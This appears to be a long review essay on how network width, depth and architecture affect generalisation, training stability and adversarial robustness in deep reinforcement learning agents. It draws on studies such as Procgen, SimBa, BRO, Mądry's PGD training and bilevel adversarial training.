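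An agent that learns better can in turn collect better training data. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, the average training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 15.2 with 409,600. The score rose between 1,600 and 409,600 levels, although in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think that the easier levels act as a curriculum, teaching skills that the agent then uses on harder ones. A network that learns general skills early may get further into each level and collect more useful experience, which would increase its advantage during training.

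Later work on Procgen shows that it matters where the parameters are. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, point out that IMPALA-CNN flattens its final grid of features into one long list, which feeds a fully connected layer. With doubled channels and 64 × 64 images, this list has 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, so a layer of 256 units needs about a million weights. With 112 × 112 images it needs 3.2 million. Averaging each channel over the grid first leaves 64 numbers and 16,384 weights at any resolution. When each network had its best resolution and width, the averaging version scored 28% higher. It also focused more closely on the relevant objects and had fewer inactive units. The better network here had far fewer parameters, so the Procgen result for channels doesn't extend to every way of adding weights.

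### Do larger networks ignore irrelevant features?

An agent can overfit to parts of the image that have no effect on the game. Song and colleagues found an example in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the score display and timer change as the agent progresses through a level. An agent that saw only the score display could still reach the target reward in training. When they covered the display during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN.

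To study this kind of overfitting in isolation, Song and colleagues built observations from two parts. For a state s, the agent sees

o = (W_c s, W_θ s),

where the matrix W_c is the same in every level and W_θ is random and differs between levels. Each part contains the whole state, so in a single level the agent can use either. Only the first part is useful in a new level.

Suppose the best action is a linear function of the state, a = Ps. In one training level, a policy can take a share α of its action from the first part and 1 − α from the second. Every value of α gives the same perfect training return, but only α = 1 works in new levels. The training reward doesn't favour that value, so performance in new levels depends on which α gradient descent reaches.

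In tests of linear policies with 100 numbers in the first part and 1,000 in the second, adding layers narrowed the generalisation gap, and so did widening a two-layer policy. Extra linear layers add no capacity, because the product of several matrices is another matrix. The improvement must therefore come from how the extra weights affect training, which is known as implicit regularisation.

The extra weights also reduced the spectral norm of the whole policy. For a linear policy this norm is the Lipschitz constant, so the larger policies were less sensitive to small changes in their input. Bounds based on the product of the layers' norms did not predict the improvement, because they grew quickly with depth while the gap shrank.

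The pattern was less regular with ordinary networks. Song and colleagues trained PPO agents on simple control tasks, each with ten training levels, and varied width and depth separately. Widening ReLU networks helped on a swimming task, and adding tanh layers helped on the cart-pole task. Stacked tanh layers trained badly on HalfCheetah because the gradients shrank during backpropagation. Residual connections made deeper ReLU networks easier to train and improved their performance on new levels.

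Another test removed the useful part of the observation, so an agent could succeed only by memorising each level. Nature-CNN memorised 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA-CNN memorised two but not five. IMPALA-Large, the largest network with 823,000 parameters, couldn't memorise even two, although it could represent more functions than the others. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the residual blocks steer training away from memorisation. The networks differ in layout as well as size, so the test doesn't show that adding parameters to one design would have the same effect.

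Larger image classifiers showed no simple trend either when trained as agents on 100 CoinRun levels. Residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers all reached the maximum training score of 10 and scored about 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on new levels, so tripling the depth made no visible difference. Scores on new levels varied more between designs, from 3.0 for AlexNet, an early classifier, to 6.5 for Inception-ResNet-v2.

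### Widths at which performance drops

Larger networks did worse in some experiments. In *Increasing Policy Network Size Does not Guarantee Better Performance*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, Berg varied the width of policy networks and tested them in new environments. Performance mostly rose with width or stayed near its best, except around one range of widths, where return dropped in both training and testing, and return in new environments varied much more than at other widths. In one scenario, performance rose up to a certain width and then fell.

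Berg suggests a link to double descent, a pattern from supervised learning. As a classifier grows, its error on new data can peak when it is just large enough to fit the training data, then fall again. At the peak, the network has so few ways to fit every training example that it must learn an irregular function. Larger networks can fit the same examples with a smoother one.

Berg acknowledges that the match with double descent is incomplete. In double descent, the training error keeps falling as the network passes the peak, but in the thesis the training return dropped too, which suggests that the agents failed to learn as well as to generalise. The scenario in which performance fell at large widths also lacks the second improvement that gives double descent its name.

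Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report preliminary evidence for the same pattern. They trained actor-critic agents with one to three layers of 64 or 128 units on Frozen-Lake, a small grid world, with 15 runs for each network. They tracked policy entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are. The smaller networks' choices became nearly fixed within 2,000 episodes, while the largest network's choices stayed more random for much longer. With three layers of 64 units, entropy fell, rose again at around episode 3,500, then fell and stayed low.

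Entropy can't establish double descent, however. A policy with low entropy strongly favors particular actions, but those actions may be bad. The experiment also had no separate test levels, which Veselý and colleagues plan to add using Procgen. Their curves show that larger networks can take longer to settle on a policy, so networks of different sizes may be at different stages of learning when compared at the same episode.

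On four standard tasks without separate test levels, *In Support of Over-Parametrization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found support for making the policy and value networks wider than usual. It warns that each width may need its own tuning. Poor tuning could also produce a dip like the one in Berg's results.

### How large networks fail without memorising levels

A large network can fail even on the task it was trained on. One cause is that a critic learns from its own estimates. Suppose a critic with a single weight w estimates the value of one state as w and the next as 2w. All rewards are zero, so the true value of both states is zero. With a discount of 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, nearly twice the estimate. If w starts above zero, each update towards the target also raises the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and more than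 10,000-fold in 100 updates. Training on the second state would bring w back down, but a replay buffer may hold too few transitions from that state.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied this kind of divergence in soft actor-critic agents with two layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation. They stopped a run when its critic's loss or average value passed a very high limit. With four updates per environment step, 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant passed this limit within 80,000 steps. None of 40 runs on three other tasks did. In a 40,000-step test on Walker2d, networks with two layers of 256 units kept their values within bounds even with 16 updates per step. Those runs also used smaller batches of data, so width may not account for the whole difference.

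A network can also lose plasticity, which is its ability to keep learning from new data. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* measures plasticity by training a partly trained network on new random targets and recording how much of its initial error it removes in a fixed number of updates. A common warning sign is a large share of dormant units, whose output is close to zero for almost every input. A network with many of these units uses less of its capacity than its size suggests.

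Dormant units and diverging value estimates don't always occur together. In Bu and colleagues' experiments on HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet the agents kept improving and their value estimates never diverged. Periodically resetting the critic improved the agents further, so the dormant units may still have limited their performance. On Walker2d and Ant, the share of dormant units early in training predicted divergence no better than chance, while early growth in the value estimates predicted it well.

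A third way agents fail is by fitting too closely to early data, which is more likely when they update their networks many times per step. Resetting the weights while keeping the replay buffer lets the network start again with a better mix of data. In the plasticity study, resets every 200,000 steps improved soft actor-critic agents on the two harder of three tasks, and the benefit grew as the researchers added more random noise to the training observations. But in the hardest conditions, diverging value estimates did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity. Some failures that look like overfitting to early data may therefore come from the critic's targets.

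*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that separates the effects of too much capacity from those of unstable targets. It compares an ordinary critic with one that keeps its random initial weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns only a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 512 × 512 layer, a rank-1 correction has 1,024 trainable parameters instead of 262,144.

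In a toy problem, the ordinary critic had the lowest error when both critics learned the true values directly, as its extra capacity would suggest. That capacity was harmful when they learned from replayed data and their own changing estimates. The restricted critic then had lower error, and a rank-1 correction worked best. Real agents may need a higher rank, but the result explains why a network size that suits a classifier, which has fixed targets, can fail in a critic.

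### Width, depth, actor and critic

Researchers have tested the effect of simply enlarging the network most thoroughly on simulated robots, with agents trained and tested on the same task. In *A Framework for Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2024) trained soft actor-critic agents on the Ant task with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of 128 to 2,048 units, with five runs per setting. The return fell as they added layers to networks with 256 units per layer, but rose steadily as they widened two-layer networks. Widening also helped at almost every other depth.

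They summarise this by saying that naively increasing capacity does not improve performance, but their own results support that only for depth. Performance declined as networks got deeper and improved as they got wider, even when the numbers of weights were similar. A network from the depth tests with 16 layers of 256 units has 15 × 256² = 983,040 weights between hidden layers, and one from the width tests with two layers of 1,024 units has 1,024² = 1,048,576. The researchers also plotted the critic's loss around its trained weights. The surface was almost bowl-shaped for the wide network and much more irregular for the deep one, which suggests that the deep network was harder to optimise.

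Ota and colleagues used a separate network to learn features by predicting the next state, connected each layer to all later ones, and collected data from many copies of the environment in parallel. The highest average return rose from 5,953 to 14,021 on Ant and from 6,093 to 14,858 on Humanoid, but barely changed on the simpler Hopper task. Much of the gain depended on extra data, because the new system collected about 88 times as many steps per second as it did without parallel collection. When every method had the same number of environment steps, theirs did worse than the smaller baselines, which had updated their networks many more times.

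Widening a plain network doesn't always help. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) widened the actor and critic of soft actor-critic agents from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters on three humanoid tasks. The return fell as plain networks grew, but kept rising over the same range with their own design. Ota and colleagues' widest two-layer network had only about 4 million weights between its hidden layers, so the two results may differ because of the range of sizes as well as the tasks.

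The SimBa network adds three components to a plain network. The first rescales each observation using a running average and standard deviation. The second is a set of residual blocks that compute x + f(LayerNorm(x)), where layer normalisation rescales the features to a standard spread and f is a small two-layer network. The third normalises the features again before the output. On a set of hard walking tasks, adding only residual connections to the plain network raised the average return by 50 points, adding only layer normalisation raised it by 150, and adding all the components together raised it by 550.

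Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, reached a similar conclusion after training more than 15,000 agents. Their method, BRO, combines residual blocks and layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights, periodic resets and more optimistic exploration. They varied the critic from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, and performance levelled off at about 5 million. Their network worked poorly when they put it into standard soft actor-critic without the changes to training, so the architecture alone wasn't enough.

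Their results on simulated dogs show what goes wrong in a plain critic. The agents in this comparison differed only in architecture:

| Measure | BRO's network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Final return | 763.5 | 167 |
| Average value estimate | 58 | 120,000 |
| Size of the gradient | 35.5 | 96,100 |
| Error against the critic's own targets | 0.38 | 60 million |

An agent can earn at most 1,000 per episode in these tasks, so the plain critic's estimates were far from any possible value. The critic had diverged and the actor was learning from meaningless estimates, so this agent had not memorised its training task.

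The effect of size also depends on which network grows. This table collects the sweeps on simulated robots:

| Study | What grew | Effect on clean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ota and colleagues | Depth of plain networks | Fell |
| Ota and colleagues | Width of plain networks | Rose |
| Lee and colleagues | Width of plain actor and critic | Fell |
| Lee and colleagues | Width of SimBa actor and critic | Rose |
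| Lee and colleagues | Width or depth of SimBa critic | Mostly rose, more for width |
| Lee and colleagues | Width or depth of SimBa actor | Mostly fell |
| Nauman and colleagues | Size of BRO critic | Rose, then levelled off |

Lee et al. and Nauman et al. both found little benefit in a larger actor. Lee et al. suggest that choosing actions may be simpler to learn than predicting values. By default, their actor has one residual block of width 128 and their critic has two of width 512. A block of width h has about 8h² weights, so the actor's block has about 131,000 and the critic's two have about 4.2 million in total.

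Later methods mostly add further limits on how the critic can change. SimbaV2, as Zhuang and colleagues describe it, rescales each weight vector to length 1 after every update and also normalises the features. They applied their low-rank corrections to SimbaV2 and to a successor of BRO, and got the best or competitive results on most tasks. Ma and colleagues improved large agents by removing weights at random before training, which produces sparse networks like those in the pruning experiments. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer's weights can stretch its input, has also helped large critics, though it did badly in the dog tasks.

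Normalisation also has drawbacks. In a test by Bu and colleagues on Walker2d, layer normalisation in the critic reduced diverging runs from 17 in 32 to none, but lowered the median return. Depth is not always harmful. VirtusLab's *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* describes agents that learn to reach goals without an external reward and gain new behaviours once their networks pass a critical depth. The decline with depth that Ota and colleagues reported may therefore be specific to plain networks trained on reward.

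### Performance on new levels and return under attack

Good performance on new levels is some evidence that a policy ignores irrelevant features. If it does, an attacker gains nothing by changing them. For example, changing the timer won't affect a Sonic agent that ignores it. But the agent can still be very sensitive to features that matter, such as an enemy's position, and an attacker can change those instead.

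Song and colleagues' linear example shows that whether a policy that generalises is also more robust can depend on the attacker's limits. In the example, one policy generalises because it uses only the 100 relevant numbers (α = 1), while another overfits by taking half of its action from the 1,000 irrelevant numbers (α = ½). If the total Euclidean size of the attacker's change is limited, the policies' sensitivities are proportional to √(α² + (1 − α)²), which is 1 for the policy that generalises and 0.71 for the overfitted one. The overfitted policy is more robust because it averages two copies of the same information.

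If the attacker can instead change every input by up to ε, as in most attacks on agents, the ranking reverses. With weights spread evenly over the inputs, the largest change in an action is roughly proportional to α√100 + (1 − α)√1,000. This is 10 for the policy that generalises and 20.8 for the overfitted one, which gives the attacker many more inputs to use. Ignoring irrelevant features therefore roughly halves that change. An agent that ignores the thousands of irrelevant pixels in a game frame could be much more robust, provided that the attacker can't do as much damage through the relevant ones.

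Rare failures also have little effect on an average over random levels. The best IMPALA-CNN agents failed on about 1.7% of new CoinRun levels. If failures depended only on the level, an attacker who could pick from 100 random levels would have about an 82% chance of finding one on which the agent fails. An attacker who designs levels or perturbs pixels has far more options, and the average success rate doesn't limit how much damage they could do.

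All the size comparisons in this section measured return without an attacker, so they don't show whether larger agents lose less return under attack. Procgen's wider networks would suit such a test, because the network that chooses the actions grew while its depth stayed fixed. SimBa and BRO would test policy size less directly because most of their growth is in the critic, and an attacker who perturbs the observations would be targeting the much smaller actor. Training with a better critic might still make the actor's policy more or less robust.

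Normalised observations complicate such a test. Suppose a joint sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 0.01. SimBa divides the readings by this value, so a change of 0.05 in the raw reading becomes a change of 5 at the network's input. A network without this step would receive a change of 0.05. An attack with the same raw ε could therefore make SimBa look fragile because of its input scaling, regardless of how its size affects robustness. A fair comparison would give both networks the same normalised inputs and set ε on that scale.

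## Adversarial training and the capacity it needs

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. Experiments on image classifiers in 2017 suggested that this takes a larger network than ordinary training. In reinforcement learning agents, adversarial training tends to raise the return under attack but lower the return without an attack. One possible reason for this loss is that the network is too small, but there are others, and the effect of widening the network would depend on which is correct.

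### Why a small classifier can fail

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers to minimise their loss under the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. They approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts from a random point within ε of the image and takes many small steps of the fast gradient sign method. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit.

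The MNIST experiments began with a small convolutional network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer. These three numbers were then doubled repeatedly, so only the width changed. Even small networks could learn to classify the digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. Wider networks did learn when trained against PGD, and their loss under attack kept falling as the width grew.

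Giving the same answer for every image can be the best that a weak network can do under this objective. If a network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on every image, whatever the attacker does. A network that classifies clean images well but gives the correct digit a probability of only 0.1% under attack has a loss of 6.9. So if a network cannot classify most images correctly throughout their neighbourhoods, training pushes it to ignore its input.

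Classifying a whole neighbourhood around each point correctly requires a more complicated boundary than classifying the points alone. Suppose two points of class A lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and one point of class B lies at (2, 1). The straight line y = 0.5 separates the classes. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.8, the classifier must be right throughout a square 1.6 units wide around each point. The squares don't overlap, but class B's square reaches down to y = 0.2, while the class A squares on either side reach up to y = 0.8. No straight line can separate them, but a V-shaped boundary that dips between the two class A squares can. A network can represent the straight line without any hidden units, but it needs two ReLU units for the V. Similarly, a policy's action has to be good for every observation that the attacker may show it, not only for the true one.

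Adversarial training also made large networks less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues' widest network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 45.8% of images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

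Ye and colleagues pruned a wider network to obtain a robust classifier of the same size as a network that had collapsed when trained from scratch. The collapse of the small networks therefore doesn't prove that they were too small to represent a robust classifier. Extra width may be needed to find robust weights even where it isn't needed to represent them.

### Large classifiers with too many weights in the wrong place

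Adding weights to an already large classifier doesn't always make it more robust. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that attacked Atari agents in 2017, varied depth and width separately in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. They started from a standard residual network for CIFAR-10 with three stages of five blocks each. To vary depth, they gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, trained all 125 combinations against PGD, and measured accuracy under a longer PGD attack.

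The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It had about half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th. The five best networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. When the researchers changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robustness, while removing them from the last stage increased it.

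Width had a similar effect. Cutting the width of the last stage to 40% of its standard value raised accuracy under attack to about 54%, roughly the same as the best result from changing depth, with 17 million parameters instead of 22 million. Cutting it to 20% reduced robustness, probably because the network had too little capacity.

Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, but this comparison mostly reflects the number of blocks in the last stage. The number of weights in a block grows with the square of its number of channels, and the last stage has 640 channels compared with 160 in the first. The last stage therefore holds about three quarters of the standard network's parameters, and only networks with nine blocks there can exceed 80 million.

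Huang and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between capacity and sensitivity. For random networks, they prove a version of the product-of-norms bound that grows with width and depth if the variance of the weights stays fixed. The bound can't explain why the last stage is the right place to cut. If all layers have the same weight variance, the formula gives early layers a larger factor than late ones, because early layers process larger images. If only sensitivity mattered, cutting the early stages should therefore help most, but it made the networks less robust.

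These results are compatible with those of Mądry and colleagues because the networks differ so much in size. Even the smallest network in the search over depth had about 7 million parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the PPO actor that Pedley and colleagues used for the hopping robot.

In their survey of robust reinforcement learning, Schott and colleagues cite the 2021 study as showing that larger models can be less robust, but they do not mention that the models were image classifiers. The result is weak evidence about agents, because a policy with two hidden layers has no stages to rebalance and is likely to be much closer than those classifiers to being too small for adversarial training.

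### Overfitting during adversarial training

A classifier can also become less robust if adversarial training goes on too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, their network's error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while its error on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the error on attacked test images rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

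Plain PGD training with early stopping matched the gains of most newer training methods. With the same architecture and attack, it had an error of 42.3% when stopped at its best point, compared with 43.4% for TRADES, then a leading method.

Rice and colleagues then varied the width of the network. Networks of every width overfitted, including the smaller ones, but the lowest error reached during training kept falling as width increased. Although longer training and greater width both let a network fit its training data more closely, longer training made it less robust while greater width made it more robust. The results of comparing network sizes could therefore depend on when training stops.

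Robust overfitting may be less of a problem for agents. The classifiers saw the same images hundreds of times, while a PPO agent collects new observations after every update. An agent that trains on a replay buffer or a fixed set of levels is more like the classifiers.

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the view that training time matters. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that infinitely wide networks achieve the best possible rate of improvement under attack if training stops early, while fitting noisy data exactly lets the error under attack grow without limit. The proof covers networks that predict numbers and undergo ordinary training, in which the weights barely move. In experiments with ordinary image classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* found that stability rose with width in four-layer networks, but in eight-layer networks it fell at first as width increased.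 The narrow eight-layer networks had trained for up to seven passes through the data and the widest for two. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

Other recent results on size depend on the kind of training and the kind of attack:

- *Concave Certificates* (2026) varied width and depth separately in classifiers adversarially trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Neither change made the gap between training and test performance under attack grow out of control.
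- *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested models that search for documents by meaning. Their robustness followed a smooth curve with model size only after adversarial training.
- *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks on image models fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random perturbations, masks and natural corruptions, so it says little about perturbations computed from a model's gradient.
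- *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) tested gradient attacks on classifiers that detect intrusions in computer networks. Deeper classifiers were more vulnerable on average, at every perturbation size.

Together, the classifier studies favour extra width during adversarial training, at least until the network is large. The evidence on depth is mixed.

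### What adversarial training does to agents

In December 2025, Li and colleagues measured how much adversarial training lowered the clean return (the return without an attack) of PPO agents on four simulated robots. They trained 17 agents with each method and reported the one with median performance. In Hopper, the ordinary agent had a clean return of 3,081 and a return of 79 under the worst of six attacks. The adversarially trained agent had returns of 2,101 and 1,001, respectively. Adversarial training therefore reduced the clean return by 32% in Hopper, and it reduced it by 72% in HalfCheetah.

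The results for the ordinary agents also show how much the choice of attack matters. In this table, "trained direction" means the method from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*:

| Task and ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic-guided | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Trained attacker | Trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
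| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

In Walker2d, the action-difference attack reduced the agent's return by 3%, while the trained-direction attack reduced it by 93%. A test with only the first three attacks would have made this agent look almost perfectly robust. Neither kind of trained attack was the strongest on every task, so a comparison of network sizes should include both.

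Oddly, the adversarially trained Hopper agent had a higher return under the critic-guided attack (3,156) than without an attack (2,101). The network could evidently produce better hopping than it did on clean observations, so the loss of clean return can't have happened because the network was too small to represent good hopping. It might still be too small to represent hopping that is both good and robust.

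### How a strong attacker can trap training

Li and colleagues attribute the lost return to traps that the strongest attacker creates for training.

Suppose small changes to the weights lead from policy A through B to C, with clean returns of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Ordinary training moves from A to C. Now suppose the strongest attacker can reduce these returns to 900, 100 and 2,500. Policy C is still the best, but moving from A to B lowers the return under attack, so training against this attacker stays at A and produces a robust agent with a mediocre return.

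In the researchers' two-state task, about a third of the starting policies ended in such a trap. The researchers also prove that the set of robust policies can consist of regions connected only through a single policy. Gradient steps are unlikely to pass through that policy.

Their remedy is to train against a weaker attacker, which works like the action-difference attack and doesn't minimise the return directly. In the example, it might take only 600 from policy B, which leaves 1,400 and lets training climb past it. The method is called bilevel because one optimisation problem, the attacker's, sits inside another, the agent's, and the two have different objectives. The full version also mixes in some ordinary training. It gave these returns, where "worst" is again the lowest return under the six attacks:

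| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, worst | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, worst | Bilevel, clean | Bilevel, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

Li and colleagues also compared the bilevel agents with three earlier kinds of robust agent. The bilevel agents' worst return was higher than that of the best earlier agent by 154% in Walker2d, 40% in HalfCheetah, 20% in Ant and 4% in Hopper. The difference in Hopper is too small to mean much, given how widely returns varied between episodes.

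Much of the improvement comes from the weaker attacker. Even without ordinary training mixed in, it roughly doubled the clean return of adversarial training in Walker2d and Ant, and more than doubled it in HalfCheetah. Mixing ordinary training into the standard method, which uses the strongest attacker, recovered the clean return but not the robustness. In Ant, that combination had a worst return of 1,185, compared with 2,825 for the bilevel method.

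### Would a wider network recover the lost return?

Li and colleagues changed the training objective rather than the size of the network, so they didn't test directly whether their adversarially trained agents needed more capacity. Such a test would have to distinguish several explanations:

| Explanation for the low return | Expected effect of a wider policy | Test at a fixed width |
|---|---|---|
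| Too little capacity | Return under attack rises until the network is large enough | Train the network to copy a wider robust policy. The copy should be less robust |
| Hard optimisation | No reliable rise, and large differences between starting weights | Use a gentler attacker or better starting weights. The return should rise |
| Attack makes the task unsolvable | No rise at any width | Weaken the attack where it blocks the task. The return should rise |
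| Overfitting to the training attacker | Return rises against that attacker but not against new ones | Train a new attacker against the finished agent. The return should fall sharply |

Even if robustness rises with width, that alone wouldn't show that a robust policy needs the extra capacity, because wide networks are often easier to train, as the experiments of Ota and colleagues suggest. A more informative test is to train a narrow network to copy a robust policy from a wide one. If the narrow network is then robust too, it had enough capacity.

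On HalfCheetah, the bilevel agent earned 4,837 without an attack and at least 3,181 under each of the six attacks, at the same ε. A policy network of the kind used in these experiments can therefore represent a much better robust policy than adversarial training found, and the task remains solvable to that level under the attacks tested. Since neither too little capacity nor the attacks themselves can explain most of the gap between 1,412 and 4,837, difficult optimisation is the most likely explanation. The bilevel agent still loses about a third of its return under the worst attack, and too little capacity could be responsible for some of that.

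In other tasks, the attack itself can prevent the agent from succeeding. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from badly corrupted observations in an open area, but the same corruption makes it fall off the bridge. If another route exists, adversarial training should teach the agent to take it. If the bridge is the only route, neither more training nor a wider network would get the agent across. The agent may instead learn to avoid the bridge and give up the reward on the other side.

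The proposed solution limits the attack in each state by how much reward it leaves within reach. For a chosen α between 0 and 1, the best policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn

Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst),

where Q_clean is the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest one. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a value of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 within reach. This permits large perturbations in open areas and only small ones on the bridge.

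Neural network agents can't calculate the best policy for every attack, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent and a critic that predicts its return for each size of perturbation. The researchers tested it on HalfCheetah using soft actor-critic agents with three hidden layers of 256 units. They first trained the agents normally, then under attack for another 30 million steps, with three runs per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns over a wide range of perturbation sizes, and 0.6 worked best. With or without an attack, these agents outperformed agents trained with perturbations of random size.

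The network size was the same throughout, so the gain came from the choice of attacks. The second and third explanations in the table both predict this gain, because a milder attack also makes optimisation easier. The gain therefore doesn't show that the stronger attacks had made HalfCheetah unsolvable. The tests used random noise and gradient attacks but no trained attacker, so the agents' worst-case return may be considerably lower than measured.

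### Overfitting to the training attack

In the same HalfCheetah experiments, agents trained with a perturbation of constant size did well at that size but lost much of their robustness when the perturbation was substantially larger or smaller. Training against a stronger attack therefore didn't guarantee robustness to a weaker one.

Mądry and colleagues saw a more extreme case in image classifiers. Networks trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method and a large ε learned to recognise that method's perturbations, which are much less varied than those of PGD. These networks did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. Agents trained against an adversarial opponent, rather than against perturbed observations, can fail in a similar way. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner lost to a new adversary, and adversarially trained Go programs have had the same problem.

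An agent can also become more sensitive to changes that no attacker chose. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained for robustness using the method of Zhang and colleagues (2020). For each agent, Korkmaz computed the smallest perturbation that changed its preferred action. The perturbations for the ordinary agents were mostly fine detail that varied from pixel to pixel, while those for the robustly trained agents contained more low-frequency patterns, which change gradually across the image.

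Korkmaz also set each pixel to zero in turn and measured how much value the agent would lose by taking the action it then preferred. In Pong, the ordinary agent's sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of about 2,500 equally important pixels, out of 7,056 in the frame. The robustly trained agent's sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of about four. Robust training had removed many of the old weaknesses but concentrated the remaining sensitivity in a few places, some of them new.

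If robustly trained agents are more sensitive to low-frequency patterns, then a uniform change in brightness, which has no fine detail, should affect them strongly. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested this along with changes in contrast, blur, rotation, small shifts, perspective and compression artefacts. The experiment compared ordinary double DQN agents with agents trained robustly, either by Zhang and colleagues' method or by RADIAL, which penalises overlaps between the ranges of values that different actions could have under attack. Both methods add a penalty to the training loss instead of training against a live attacker. Korkmaz measured the damage from 0 (no loss of score) to 1 (a fall to the game's minimum score), averaged over ten runs.

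Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 units brought the damage close to 1 for the robustly trained agents and had a negligible effect on the ordinary ones. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, 20 units is about 8%. The ordinary agents also lost less performance over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression. Korkmaz concludes that making agents robust to small worst-case perturbations can make them less robust to natural changes.

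The results are less one-sided when each change has a single fixed strength, which Korkmaz chose to damage the ordinary agents:

| Game and change | Ordinary | Zhang and colleagues' method | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
| BankHeist, blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
| BankHeist, compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Pong, brightness and contrast | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
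| Pong, blur | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Pong, compression | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of these changes ruined every agent's score, so they reveal little about which kind of agent is more robust. The clearest difference favours robust training. Blur destroyed the ordinary BankHeist agent's score but hardly affected the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method. Blur removes fine detail, so an agent that has learned to ignore it loses little. The evidence against robust training therefore comes mainly from the tests of moderate strength, especially the brightness test.

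Even the smallest of those brightness changes, a shift of 3.1 units, was about three times as large as any change the training covered. Zhang and colleagues' method protected the Atari agents against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, or one unit. The agents therefore had no guarantee against the larger shift, but this doesn't explain why they did worse than agents with no robust training.

Li and colleagues list Korkmaz's 2023 paper in their references, but all six of their attacks stay within the training limit ε, so their results don't address its criticism. Their analysis of how policies change during training suggests, contrary to Korkmaz, that enough robustness may improve generalisation. Both claims could be true if training at a given ε helps with some kinds of new input and harms others, as it did with blur and brightness.

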